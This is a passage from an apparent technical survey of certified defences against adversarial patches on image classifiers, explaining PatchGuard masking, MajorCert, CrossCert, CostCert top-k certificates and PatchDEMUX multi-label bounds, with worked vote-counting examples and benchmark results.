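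Xiang and colleagues explain in PatchGuard's appendix that pixels at the edge of a region have little influence because fewer paths connect them to the output. In one dimension, with two convolutional layers that each combine three neighbouring values, the output depends on five inputs, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to it. With a third layer, there are seven inputs, with 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths. The imbalance grows exponentially with the number of layers. This agrees with what Metzen and Yatsura saw when they attacked their own models, but it doesn't prove that an edge pixel can never flip a vote, because the weights matter too.

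Even if the attacker can flip each vote separately, there may be no single patch that flips them all. Suppose that one pixel p, with a value between 0 and 1, affects two votes. The first flips only if p is above 0.6, and the second only if p is below 0.4. The attacker can flip either vote but not both, but the location rule counts both as lost.

Metzen and Yatsura suggest interval bounds on the affected votes for region scores that take any value between 0 and 1, but the idea also works for yes-or-no votes. If the intervals show that a vote stays the same whatever the patch at location l contains, the certificate can count it as a clean vote.

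A few such votes can be enough. In the strip example with 20, 6 and 6 votes, suppose one window of eight strips contains seven votes for the correct label, none for the first wrong label and one for the second. Among the clean votes, the correct label leads the first wrong label 13 to 6. The patch could change eight votes, which is more than this lead of 7, so the location rule fails. Now suppose interval bounds prove that one of the seven correct votes cannot change. The lead among fixed votes rises to 8 and the patch could change only seven votes, so the check against this label passes. Each correct vote that the bounds prove fixed adds one to the left side of the inequality and removes one from the right.

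The vote rules need only one set of network outputs for all locations, but the intervals must be recomputed for each location. A verifier could limit this computation by calculating intervals only where the location rule fails. The width of the intervals is probably a bigger obstacle. Unlike the training used by Chiang and colleagues, BagCert's training does nothing to keep intervals narrow, so the bounds would most likely help only for votes that depend on very few patch pixels.

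Separate intervals for each vote also don't solve the problem with pixel p, because each of the two votes can be lost. The verifier would have to bound the two votes together or split the range of p. If it splits the range at 0.5, the first vote is safe in the lower half and the second in the upper half, so at most one vote is lost. For a full 5×5 patch, splitting soon takes too much computation, as it does for whole networks.

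### Masking suspicious votes

PatchGuard keeps the free-vote assumption but changes how the classifier adds up evidence, which can be votes, confidence values or raw scores from small image regions. For each label, the classifier finds the window with the most evidence for that label, deletes that evidence and adds up the rest. It then returns the label with the largest remaining total.

The window is as large as the area a patch can affect. If each region is r pixels wide and neighbouring regions start t pixels apart, the window for a patch of side m has side (m + r − 1)/t, rounded up. For a 32×32 patch on an ImageNet photograph, with regions 17 pixels wide and starting 8 pixels apart, this gives a 6×6 window on a 26×26 grid.

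Suppose that the attacker produces an amount e of evidence for a wrong label c inside the patch's window, and that a_c(l) is the amount of evidence for c outside it. The classifier deletes the window with the most evidence for c. This is either the patch's own window, which contains e, or another window that contains at least as much. The remaining evidence for c is therefore at most a_c(l) + e − e = a_c(l), however large e is.

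The correct label suffers twice. The attacker can erase its evidence inside the patch's window, and the classifier then deletes the heaviest window of what is left. Write h(l) for the evidence in that second window. Ties aside, the masked classifier keeps the correct label if

a_y(l) − a_c(l) > h(l) for every location l and every wrong label c.

This is the location rule with h(l) in place of k(l). With yes-or-no votes, eight strips contain at most eight votes for the correct label, so h(l) cannot exceed 8. Masking can therefore be certified on any image where the location rule certifies the plain vote.

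Masking can also protect images on which the plain vote is open to attack. In the example with seven correct votes in one window, an attacker with free votes beats the plain vote by 14 to 13. No certificate for the plain vote that relies on the free-vote assumption alone could therefore pass on this image. The masked classifier deletes the eight votes in the patch's window, which leaves the wrong label with 6. If no eight neighbouring strips hold more than six of the correct label's other 13 votes, at least 7 of them remain, and the correct label wins. Masking succeeds because it makes a different classifier, with its own set of robust images. The masked classifier's certificate is exact under the same assumption, since giving every vote in reach to c brings both labels to their worst case at once.

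Xiang and colleagues compared masking with derandomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches. Masking raised certified accuracy from 56.2% to 57.7% and clean accuracy from 83.9% to 84.6%. Much of this gain seems to come from using confidence values instead of votes, because masking with plain votes gave 56.8% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy. If both tests used the same voting thresholds, checking locations separately could have added at most 0.6 points to certified accuracy for these strips, far less than it added for BagCert.

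Masking makes a larger difference for raw scores, which have no upper limit, so a patch that produces one enormous score can outweigh any lead in a plain sum. Clipped BagNet, another defence from 2020, maps every score into the range from −1 to 1. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it certified 9.3% of CIFAR-10 images against 5×5 patches, while masking certified 47.3% with a similar network. Part of the difference comes from PatchGuard's training, which deletes the window with the most evidence for the correct class. With ordinary training, masking certified 31.7%.

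Because masking is part of the classifier, the defender has to choose the window size before seeing any attack, whereas a plain vote uses the patch size only in the proof. For 2×2 patches on CIFAR-10, a window of matching size certified 63.8% of the images, and a window large enough for 8×8 patches certified 52.8%. Zhou and colleagues cite other researchers who call PatchGuard's guarantee "brittle", and they note that a proper size is hard to choose. They also warn that clean accuracy keeps falling as the window grows. In PatchGuard's own tests on CIFAR-10, the drop was small, from 84.5% with the 2×2 window to 83.3% with the 8×8 window.

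A tighter proof can certify some of the images that an oversized window leaves uncertified. When the window is larger than the area the patch can affect, a window that covers the patch also deletes some of the wrong label's clean evidence around it. The wrong label's total is then at most a_c(l) minus this extra evidence, but the original bound doesn't subtract it. Xiang and colleagues tested both bounds on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a window sized for patches that cover 3% of the image. Against patches that cover 1%, the original bound certified 83.0% of the images and the tighter one 87.1%.

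## MajorCert: enumerating the label combinations a patch could cause

The location rule is exact for a single vote under the free-vote assumption, but a defender can also run several voting classifiers and return the label that most of them output. One patch at one location must then change the outputs of enough classifiers at once to change the returned label. In a short 2023 conference paper, Zhou and three colleagues presented MajorCert, a certificate for such a group.

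MajorCert combines three classifiers that use derandomized smoothing. One counts votes from vertical strips of the image (columns), one from horizontal strips (rows) and one from square blocks. Each classifier returns the label with the most votes, and MajorCert outputs the label that at least two of them return. If all three labels differ, it outputs the one with the lowest class number.

A simple way to certify this group is to require that two of the three classifiers be certified on their own. Those two then return the correct label whatever the patch contains, so the majority is correct. But this rule treats a classifier that fails at one patch location as if it failed everywhere, and it ignores which wrong labels the patch could produce. PatchGuard also checks for such labels at each location, but it fails to certify an image as soon as it finds one. MajorCert records the labels and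 checks whether they could change the majority.

### Which labels are within reach

Take one patch location l and one of the three classifiers. As before, k(l) is the number of its votes in reach and a_c(l) is the number of its clean votes for label c. An attacker with free votes who wants this classifier to return c does best to give all k(l) votes to c. Ties aside, the attacker can therefore make the classifier return exactly the labels in the set

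S(l) = { c : a_c(l) + k(l) ≥ a_d(l) for every other label d }.

In the earlier example with 32 strips, one patch location left 13 clean votes for the correct label, 6 for the first wrong label and 5 for the second. The patch could change the other eight votes. If it gives all eight to the first wrong label, that label wins with 14. If it gives them to the second, that label ties with 13. A label with no clean votes can get at most 8, so it cannot win. S(l) therefore contains the correct label, the first wrong label and, if it wins the tie, the second.

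The classifier's original answer always belongs to its set, because the attacker may leave the image as it is.

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly looser test for a related defence, comparing c only with the original answer. Suppose the clean votes are 8 for the original answer, 13 for a label d and 3 for c. The test lists c because 3 + 8 is more than 8, although d would still win with 13 votes. Such extra labels can make a certificate fail unnecessarily but never make it unsound.

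### The lemma

Let S1(l), S2(l) and S3(l) be the sets for the column, row and block classifiers. MajorCert takes one label from each set in every possible way and finds the majority label of each combination. The image passes if every combination at every location gives the original answer. In symbols, the lemma states that if

majority(s1, s2, s3) = f(x)

for every location l and all labels s1 in S1(l), s2 in S2(l) and s3 in S3(l), then f(x') = f(x) for every patched image x' in B(x).

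To prove it, take any patched image x' and let l be the location of its patch. The patch doesn't change the clean votes at l, so whatever it contains, the column classifier returns a label in S1(l), the row classifier one in S2(l) and the block classifier one in S3(l). MajorCert has checked this combination of labels, so their majority is f(x).

The proof requires of the classifiers only that each set contain every label a patch at l could cause. MajorCert could therefore also use other kinds of classifiers, as long as such sets can be computed for them.

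Under the free-vote assumption, the check is exact if the sets are exact. Each ablation votes in only one of the three classifiers, so an attacker who controls every vote the patch affects can produce any combination on the list.

### A worked example

The MajorCert paper gives an example with labels c1, c2 and c3, in which the original answer is c2. At one patch location, the three sets are {c1, c2}, {c2} and {c2, c3}. They give 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 combinations:

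| Column, row and block labels | Majority answer |
|---|---|
| c2, c2, c2 | c2 |
| c1, c2, c2 | c2 |
| c2, c2, c3 | c2 |
| c1, c2, c3 | c1, by the tie rule |

In the last combination each label has one vote, and c1 wins because it has the smallest index, so the certificate fails. If the third set is {c2} instead, only (c1, c2, c2) and (c2, c2, c2) are possible. Both give c2, so the location passes.

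With the original sets, no wrong label can get two votes. The location fails only because ties go to the label with the smallest index, and c1 comes before c2. If the original answer had the smallest index of the three, it would win the tie and the location would pass.

### How many combinations there are

Three classifiers and ten classes give at most 10³ = 1,000 label combinations per location, or 784,000 for all 784 locations of a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image. A computer can check these quickly. With 1,000 classes, the maximum is a billion combinations per location.

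The sets are usually much smaller than that, because a label with no clean votes is within reach only if no other label has more than k(l) clean votes. Zhou and colleagues (2025) used vertical strips 19 pixels wide in their ImageNet experiments, and a 32×32 patch overlaps 50 of them. If one strip starts in each of the 224 columns, the other 174 votes are clean. If one label has at least 51 of these, at most 123 other labels can have any clean votes, so the set contains at most 124 labels.

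Listing every way to distribute the votes would be far harder. Zhou and colleagues count the ways to divide the attacker's votes among the wrong labels, and their formula gives about 10^86 for 50 votes and 1,000 classes. MajorCert doesn't need to list these because the majority depends only on which label wins each classifier's vote, not on the vote counts.

In fact, a program can get MajorCert's result without listing the combinations at all. Call a classifier safe at location l if its set there contains only the original answer y. Let t(l) be the number of safe classifiers and N_c(l) the number of classifiers whose sets contain the wrong label c. Then every combination gives y exactly when

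t(l) > N_c(l) for every wrong label c,

where equality is also enough if y comes before c in the list. To see why, consider an attacker who wants c to win. The best combination for this attacker has every classifier that can return c do so, and has every other unsafe classifier return some other wrong label. This leaves y with t(l) votes and c with N_c(l), and no combination is worse for y in its contest with c. For three classifiers and 1,000 classes, the program needs to look up at most 3,000 entries per location instead of a billion combinations.

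### When the combinations help

With three classifiers, a location passes under this rule in only two cases. In the first, at least two classifiers are safe there. In the second, exactly one is safe, the other two have no wrong label in common, and y comes before all of their wrong labels in the list.

With only three classifiers, differences between the wrong labels help only when the tie rule favours the correct label y. The usual numbering of CIFAR-10 puts airplanes first and trucks last. If ties go to the lowest-numbered label, the correct label wins every three-way tie it is part of for an airplane image and none for a truck image. Zhou and colleagues assume in their 2025 certificate that the correct label loses all ties, because the tie rule may be unknown. Under that assumption, MajorCert's check on three classifiers is simply whether two of them are safe at each location.

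The labels would be more useful with a larger group of classifiers. Suppose two of five classifiers are safe at a location, and a patch there can push each of the other three to only one wrong label, different for each. The original answer then has at least two votes and every wrong label has at most one, so the location passes under any tie rule. It is hard to guess how often this would happen, but classifiers trained on the same images tend to confuse the same classes, such as cats and dogs, so their wrong labels may often be the same.

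The larger benefit of using three classifiers comes when they fail at different patch locations. Suppose the column classifier is safe everywhere, the row classifier fails only for patches near the bottom of the image, and the block classifier fails only for patches near the top. Only the column classifier is certified on its own, so the simple rule, which requires two certified classifiers, does not certify the image. MajorCert does, because the column classifier and at least one of the others are safe at every location.

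The shape of the strips limits this benefit. Moving a patch up or down does not change which vertical strips it overlaps, so the column classifier's set depends only on the patch's horizontal position. Likewise, the row classifier's set depends only on the vertical position. If the column classifier fails at some horizontal position and the row classifier fails at some vertical position, a patch with that horizontal and vertical position makes both fail.

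For example, suppose the column classifier fails at only one of the 28 horizontal positions of a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, and the row classifier fails at only one of the 28 vertical positions. Each is safe at 756 of the 784 patch locations, but both fail at one location. MajorCert can then certify the image only if the block classifier is safe there and the tie rule favours the original answer. Apart from such ties, MajorCert can certify an image only if the column classifier or the row classifier is certified on its own. The improvement over the simple rule comes from images on which one of these two is certified and the other fails only where the block classifier is safe.

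A group of classifiers based on blocks of different sizes would not have this weakness, since where a block classifier fails depends on both coordinates. But blocks centred on the same part of an object contain much the same pixels, so these classifiers might often fail at the same locations.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The 2023 paper tested MajorCert in a case study on CIFAR-10, where the group's clean accuracy was 88.1%. Its certified accuracy compares with PatchGuard's as follows:

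| Patch | MajorCert | PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| 5×5 | 57.8% | 57.2% |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so these differences would amount to 140 and 60 images on the full test set. The difference for 5×5 patches is too small to matter much. PatchGuard's certified accuracy in Xiang and colleagues' own tests with strips was almost the same as MajorCert's.

MajorCert and PatchGuard use different classifiers, so comparing them does not show how much of the gain comes from MajorCert's tighter check. Its higher clean accuracy must come from its three networks and how they vote, because the enumeration is used only in the proof and never changes a prediction. Together, the three networks are about 3.5 points ahead of PatchGuard with strips in Xiang and colleagues' tests. For 5×5 patches, MajorCert's main advantage over earlier strip defences therefore seems to be higher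 clean accuracy with about the same certified accuracy.

As a control for the enumeration, the MajorCert paper's results table includes a row with the accuracy MajorCert would have if its majority check were disabled. MajorCert's gain in accuracy over that row is a better measure of the check's contribution than its lead over PatchGuard.

A fuller test would apply three certificates to the same trained classifiers and images. The strictest would require two classifiers to be certified on their own, the next would require two to be safe at each location, though not necessarily the same two, and the last would be MajorCert's full check. Each certifies every image that the stricter ones certify, so the differences in the number of certified images would show separately how much the locations and the labels add. Given the geometry of the strips and the role of ties, the labels would probably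 add little.

Better networks and other kinds of defence have since raised certified accuracy much more than the enumeration did. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested PatchCleanser, which classifies copies of the image with regions masked out, on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224×224 pixels. With a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small tiles, pretrained on a much larger image collection, PatchCleanser certified 88.71% of the images against patches covering 2.4% of the pixels, the same share as a 5×5 patch on the original image. With ResNet-50, an older kind of network, it certified 79.42%.

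### Comparing wrong labels to detect a patch

Certified detection benefits more from the fact that two classifiers might not share a wrong label. Zhou and colleagues use this in CrossCert, which runs PatchCleanser alongside a voting classifier and raises a warning if their answers differ. To cause a wrong answer without a warning, an attacker needs one patch that makes both return the same wrong label. CrossCert doesn't take a majority vote across the two classifiers, so it needs no tie rule.

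For each patch location, CrossCert lists the wrong labels that each of the two defences could return without a warning. If the two lists share no label at any location, the system will always warn when a patch changes its answer. CrossCert can therefore certify detection even if both defences are vulnerable at the same location.

A simpler version, CrossCert-base, ignores these lists. It certifies an image if PatchCleanser is certified on its own, or if the voting classifier is certified and both return the same label on the clean image. Zhou and colleagues compared the share of images with certified detection under both versions:

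| Dataset and patch area | Network | CrossCert-base | CrossCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | Vision Transformer | 90.75% | 91.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | ResNet-50 | 82.18% | 84.23% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.4% | Vision Transformer | 80.85% | 84.01% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.4% | ResNet-50 | 68.47% | 78.74% |
| ImageNet, 2% | Vision Transformer | 61.07% | 63.15% |
| ImageNet, 2% | ResNet-50 | 55.62% | 57.76% |

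On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the largest gain is about 10 points. It comes with a ResNet-50 whose voting classifier seems to have been weak. Zhou and colleagues suspect that its training settings partly caused this. Most of the other gains are between one and three points.

Comparing the lists accounts for only part of this gain. Some of it comes from a tighter vote check, since the full version of CrossCert checks each location separately, while CrossCert-base certifies its voting classifier with the 2Δ rule. Some also comes from more frequent warnings. The full version warns in some additional cases where PatchCleanser's answer has no guarantee, which shortens the list of wrong labels that an attacker could produce without triggering a warning.

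The comparison itself takes little time. Certifying a CIFAR test set took about nine hours on four GPUs, and running the two defences accounted for 99.8% of that time on average.

### Combinations that no patch can produce

MajorCert computes each classifier's set separately and then allows every combination of the sets' members. This amounts to letting three attackers each place their own patch at the same location. A real attack uses only one patch, and all three classifiers receive parts of it as input.

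Changing the labels of two classifiers can therefore require different patches, just as changing the two votes required opposite values of one pixel. Suppose that, for patches at some location, the row classifier always outputs "dog", while the column and block classifiers can each be pushed from "dog" to "cat", but never by the same patch. The label sets for the column and block classifiers both contain "cat", so MajorCert lists the combination in which both output "cat" and outvote the row classifier. It then fails to certify the image, even if the image is robust.

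Even exact sets would not prevent this failure, because each set lists the possible labels but not the patch contents that cause them. As with single votes, preventing it would require analyzing the column and block classifiers together.

Ruling out a combination of column and block labels exactly is difficult for a realistic patch. With strips of width 4 and blocks of side 12, a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image can change 8 column votes and 256 block votes. A verifier would have to track the patch's 75 values through 264 runs of the networks at once. Even a single run of an image classifier is usually too much for the exact verifiers described earlier.

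An attack is a more practical way to learn about the images that MajorCert fails to certify. For each one, MajorCert has found a patch location and a combination of labels that would change the prediction. An attacker can search at that location for a single patch that causes the classifiers to output those labels simultaneously.

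## Top-k and multi-label predictions: one attack shared among labels

MajorCert can fail to certify a robust image because it allows combinations of answers that no single patch could cause. Certificates can have the same problem when a classifier returns several labels, either as a ranked list of guesses or because the image shows several objects. If a certificate checks each label separately and then adds up the failures, the total may include failures that no single patch could cause together.

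### Keeping the true label on a short list

A shopping app that searches by photo usually shows several products, and the user can pick the right one if it is on the list. Zhou and colleagues, who presented the CostCert certificate in 2025, show two product photos from an earlier attack. A patch pushed the right product to second place on Taobao in one case and out of the top two on JD.com in the other.

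A top-K guarantee means that the true label stays among the first K answers, whatever the patch contains and wherever it is. The capital K avoids confusion with k(l), the number of votes in reach at location l. With K = 1, this is ordinary certified recovery. The guarantee gets weaker as K grows and is meaningless when K equals the number of classes. It also doesn't cover the other answers on the list, so an attacker may still be able to put a wrong answer first, such as a counterfeit product.

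The smallest K at which a certificate passes is a useful measure for a single image, like the largest certifiable patch. Two certificates may both fail at K = 1, but one may pass at K = 2 and the other only at K = 1,000.

### The pairwise rule

The location rule for a single vote extends easily to longer lists. At patch location l, a wrong label c can draw level with the true label y if

a_c(l) + k(l) ≥ a_y(l),

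where a_c(l) and a_y(l) are the two labels' clean votes. If fewer than K wrong labels meet this condition at every location, the true label stays in the top K, because the other wrong labels cannot catch up even with every vote in reach. Clipped BagNet and PatchGuard both use this pairwise rule for top-k guarantees, PatchGuard with its masked totals.

For K = 1 this is the location rule, which is exact under the free-vote assumption. But two wrong labels must catch up to push the true label out of the top two, and they have to share the votes. The pairwise rule tests each wrong label as if it could have all of them.

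Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with 17 ablations, of which nine vote for Panda, the true label, four for Dog and four for Cat. A patch at one location overlaps three of the Panda votes, leaving Panda with six clean votes. With the three overlapped votes, Dog could reach seven, and so could Cat. The pairwise rule therefore counts two labels that can overtake Panda and certifies only that Panda stays in the top three, which guarantees nothing because there are only three classes.

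There are only four ways to divide the three votes between Dog and Cat:

| Votes added to Dog | Votes added to Cat | Dog's total | Cat's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Panda has six votes in every row, and Dog and Cat never both reach six, so Panda comes second at worst, even if it loses every tie. The attacker could leave some of the votes with Panda, but that would only raise Panda's total.

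In this example, the attacker in effect has six votes under the pairwise rule instead of three. With 1,000 classes, the attacker has Δ votes for each of the 999 wrong labels, so the assumed total is 999 times too large.

### Too many allocations to list

Listing the allocations settles the Panda example, but the list soon becomes too long. To count them, put the attacker's Δ votes in a row and insert dividers between the shares of the different wrong labels. With C classes there are C − 1 wrong labels and therefore C − 2 dividers. Votes and dividers together fill Δ + C − 2 places, and each choice of places for the dividers gives a different allocation. The number of allocations is

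(Δ + C − 2) choose (C − 2).

For three votes and three classes, this is 4 choose 1, or 4. For the earlier ImageNet example, with 50 votes in reach and 1,000 classes, it is 1,048 choose 998, or about 10^86. A program would need to check that many allocations at every location.

Listing only the sets of wrong labels that might overtake the true label is still too slow, because for top-5 predictions there are about 8 × 10^12 sets of five wrong labels at each location.

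### The smallest number of added votes

CostCert avoids both lists by computing how many votes the attacker would need. To push the true label out of the top K, at least K wrong labels must each have at least as many votes as the true label, assuming it loses ties. In the worst case, the true label keeps only its clean votes, a_y(l). A wrong label c with fewer clean votes needs a_y(l) − a_c(l) more to tie, and one already tied or ahead needs none.

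The cheapest K labels to lift are those with the most clean votes, because replacing any of them with a label that has fewer would never lower the cost. The smallest number of added votes is therefore

cost_K(l) = the sum of max(0, a_y(l) − a_c(l)) over the K wrong labels with the most clean votes at l.

The certificate passes if

cost_K(l) > Δ for every location l.

Zhou and colleagues' formula sets aside the labels that are already level or ahead, but it gives the same result. To push Panda out of the top two (K = 2), the attacker needs (6 − 4) + (6 − 4) = 4 votes but has only three. No other patch location requires fewer, because a patch that overlaps fewer Panda votes leaves Panda with more clean votes without adding any to Dog or Cat. Panda is therefore certified in the top two, but not in first place, because the attacker can bring one rival level with it using only two votes.

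The difference between the two rules can be much larger with many classes. Take 224 strips, each 19 pixels wide, and a 39×39 patch, which reaches 57 votes and leaves 167 clean. Suppose that the clean votes at one location are 55 for the true label and 45, 35, 20 and 12 for four wrong labels. The attacker can give any label 57 votes, which is more than 55, so the pairwise rule counts all 999 wrong labels as threats, including the 995 with no clean votes, and certifies nothing below K = 1,000. The three strongest wrong labels trail the true label by 10, 20 and 35 votes. Bringing two of them level with it takes 30 votes, which is within the attacker's 57, but bringing all three level takes 65. CostCert therefore passes at this location for K = 3.

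The same sums give the smallest certifiable K directly. At each location, a program sorts the wrong labels by clean votes and adds up their shortfalls until the total exceeds Δ. The number of labels added is the smallest K for that location, and the largest of these numbers over all locations is the smallest K for the image. Zhou and colleagues report that analysing the ImageNet validation set took 1,048 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds for each of its 50,000 images, excluding the time the network needs to produce the votes.

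Any image that passes the pairwise rule also passes CostCert's check. If fewer than K wrong labels can catch up with the true label, even when the attacker gives a label every vote in reach, then every group of K wrong labels includes at least one that the attacker cannot raise far enough. Raising the whole group takes at least as many votes as raising that label, so the attacker cannot do that either.

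### When the cost check is exact

Zhou and colleagues prove that CostCert is sound and that it certifies everything the pairwise rule certifies. They do not prove that it always gives the same result as listing every allocation, but this is easy to show under suitable conditions.

Assume free votes, one vote per ablation and a true label that loses all ties. Suppose also that, at some location, the K strongest wrong labels lack no more votes in total than are in reach there. The attacker can then give each of these labels the votes it lacks and add any left over to one of them, so that K wrong labels tie with or beat the true label. A full enumeration would include this allocation, so it would fail as well.

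CostCert compares the cost with Δ, the largest number of votes a patch can reach at any location, instead of k(l). The two are equal for strips that wrap around the edges of the image, because a patch then reaches the same number of strips wherever it is. If the ablations do not wrap around, a patch near the edge reaches fewer of them, so the check may fail there unnecessarily. Using k(l) would fix this. If the true label is known to win its ties, every wrong label needs one vote more than its shortfall, so CostCert underestimates the total cost by up to K votes.

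The condition that each ablation casts one vote matters more. In Levine and Feizi's original design, an ablation can vote for several labels at once. An attacker who can choose those votes freely could make the same three ablations vote for both Dog and Cat. The labels would no longer have to share votes, so CostCert's proof would not apply and the pairwise rule would already be exact. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by counting only each ablation's top label.

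### Results on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer on strips 19 pixels wide and ran both rules on its votes. They also ran PatchGuard, which masks suspicious votes, with the same network. For patches covering 3% of the image, the certified accuracies were as follows:

| True label in the top | Clean accuracy without masking | Pairwise rule | PatchGuard | CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
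| 1 | 70.3% | 37.0% | 40.0% | 37.0% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 42.8% | 48.7% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 45.1% | 53.3% | 56.5% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 46.4% | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 47.2% | 58.3% | 64.0% |

The pairwise rule and CostCert have identical top-1 figures because both reduce to the location rule when K = 1. The attacker then has to raise only one rival label, so it does not have to divide the votes among several.

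For the top five, CostCert certifies 64.0% of the images and the pairwise rule 47.2%. Both use the same votes, so the difference of 16.8 points, or about 8,400 validation images, comes entirely from the tighter certificate. These images are robust in this sense, but the pairwise rule does not certify them. The gain is smaller for smaller patches. When the patch covers 1% of the image, CostCert certifies 69.6% and the pairwise rule 58.5%.

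The comparison with PatchGuard is less direct because masking changes the classifier. Masking gives PatchGuard a three-point advantage at K = 1 but lowers clean accuracy from 70.3% to 68.5%. From K = 2 on, CostCert certifies more images at this patch size. Zhou and colleagues note that the two methods could be combined but leave this to future work. Combining them would require a new cost formula for masked totals, because deleting a window can also remove votes the attacker has added.

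The pattern is the same on two other datasets. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, CostCert certifies that the true label stays in the top five for 66.8% of images against patches covering 2.4% of the image, compared with 58.4% for PatchGuard and 48.1% for the pairwise rule. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures are 68.4%, 63.9% and 53.3%.

On ImageNet, 23.7% of the images have the true label in the top five without an attack but get no certificate from CostCert at the 3% patch size. Zhou and colleagues did not attack their classifiers, so it is unclear how many of these images a patch could break. The free-vote assumption may overestimate the attacker more here than it does for a single winner. To push the true label out of the top five, a patch may have to make some strips vote for one wrong label and neighbouring strips for another, which is probably harder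 than making them all vote for the same label.

### Very large patches

The pairwise rule fails completely once a patch can reach half of the votes. A 96×96 patch covers about 18% of a 224×224 image and reaches 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 of the 224 strips. Even if every strip votes for the true label, only 110 of these votes are clean. The attacker can give any other label 114 votes, so the pairwise rule counts every other label as a threat.

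Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 ImageNet images on which all 224 strips vote for the true label. With 96×96 patches, the pairwise rule certifies each of them only for K = 1,000, which is trivial because ImageNet has 1,000 labels. PatchGuard does no better, because the window it deletes can cover all 110 votes for the true label that the patch leaves untouched. CostCert certifies all 2,365 images for K = 2, because the attacker controls only 114 votes and would need 220 to lift two wrong labels to 110 each.

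At this patch size, the other two methods certify no images, while CostCert still certifies 29.9% to 57.3%, depending on which of the three datasets is used and whether the list has five or ten answers.

If the true label has no more clean votes at some location than the patch can reach, the pairwise rule certifies nothing below K = 1,000 for that image. This probably explains why its average smallest certified K on ImageNet is 333 even for 16×16 patches, compared with 199 for PatchGuard. The smallest K can rise abruptly as the patch grows. For one picture of a marmot, all three methods certify the true label in first place against 16×16 patches. At 48×48, the smallest K is 4 for CostCert, 7 for PatchGuard and 1,000 for the pairwise rule. At 80×80, it is 11 for CostCert and 1,000 for both of the others.

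### Images with several true labels

A photograph of a street may have several correct labels, such as dog, bicycle and person. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending CostCert to such images by requiring every true label to stay in the top K and checking each label separately. For this requirement, separate checks give a bound no looser than a joint check would, because any attack that violates it must push at least one true label out of the top K, and the check for that label covers the attack.

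Checking each label separately gives a loose bound on how many labels survive an attack, because each label may be vulnerable to some patch even though no single patch can remove them all. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) addresses this problem for multi-label classifiers, which answer yes or no for every class instead of ranking the classes. A patch can make such a classifier miss an object or report one that is absent. Recall is the share of the objects present that the classifier reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

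The basic PatchDEMUX certificate treats every class as a separate yes-or-no problem and applies an existing patch certificate to it. Jacob and colleagues use the masking defence PatchCleanser for this, but a voting defence would also work. Let T be the number of classes that are present and certified, N the number that are present but not certified, and F the number that are absent and not certified. In the worst case, the classifier misses all N and wrongly reports all F, which gives

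certified recall = T / (T + N),

certified precision = T / (T + F).

Both are lower bounds that hold for any patch, but they may be too low because the patch that endangers one class can be in a different place from the patch that endangers another.

Suppose that in the street photograph, a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog or the bicycle from the classifier, and a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three classes is certified on its own, so the basic certificate gives a recall of 0. But a single patch cannot be in both places, so it can remove at most two of the three labels. At least one label survives, so the certified recall is 1/3.

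To use this, let u_i(l) be 1 if the certificate for class i fails at patch location l and 0 if it passes there. For the classes that are present, the two certificates bound the number of missed objects as follows:

basic: the sum over i of (the maximum over l of u_i(l)),

one location: the maximum over l of (the sum over i of u_i(l)).

The basic bound is the number of classes that are vulnerable at one or more patch locations. The tighter bound, which Jacob and colleagues call location-aware certification, is the largest number of classes that are vulnerable at any single location. It can never exceed the basic bound, and the two are equal only if all the classes counted in the basic bound are vulnerable at the same location. The same calculation for the absent classes limits the number of false reports.

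For PatchCleanser, the locations in this calculation are 36 overlapping masks, chosen so that every possible patch fits inside at least one. A mask is safe for a class if the classifier predicts that class correctly whenever the mask is applied, alone or together with any of the other 35. Each run of the network on a masked image predicts all the classes, so the tighter bound can reuse the runs the basic certificate already requires.

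The basic certificate also holds against several patches if the certificate for each class does, whereas the location-aware version holds only against a single patch.

### How much the shared location adds

Jacob and colleagues tested both versions on two collections of everyday photographs, MS-COCO with 80 classes and PASCAL VOC with 20. A multi-label classifier reports a class when its score exceeds a threshold, and changing this threshold trades precision against recall. Average precision combines the results for many thresholds into one number, at most 100. For patches covering 2% of the image, the certified average precision was:

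| Dataset and network | Basic | One location |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, Vision Transformer | 41.8 | 44.9 |
| MS-COCO, ResNet | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| PASCAL VOC, Vision Transformer | 54.9 | 56.0 |

On MS-COCO, the Vision Transformer had an average precision of 85.3 without an attack, so most of the gap between clean and certified performance remains even with the tighter bound. The tighter bound helps most at intermediate thresholds. It raises certified precision from 51.0% to 56.0% at 50% certified recall, but by only 0.3 points at 25%. Fine-tuning the network on images with parts hidden raised certified average precision by 6 to 7 points, about twice as much as the tighter bound did. The tighter bound added about three points with or without this training, so the two improvements add up.

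The smaller gain on PASCAL VOC fits how the method works. If only one class in an image fails, both certificates give the same result. Images on which several classes fail are probably less common in PASCAL VOC, because it has 20 classes instead of 80 and its certified accuracy is higher to begin with. Jacob and colleagues also conclude that the tighter bound helps most where the basic one is weak.

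The idea of a shared location first appeared in Multi-Label PatchCleanser, an earlier version of the defence. In *WIP*, a February 2024 workshop paper, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal counted how many classes failed at each mask and took the highest count. On MS-COCO with a ResNet and a fixed threshold, this raised certified precision from 47.4% to 49.9% and certified recall from 38.6% to 40.0%.

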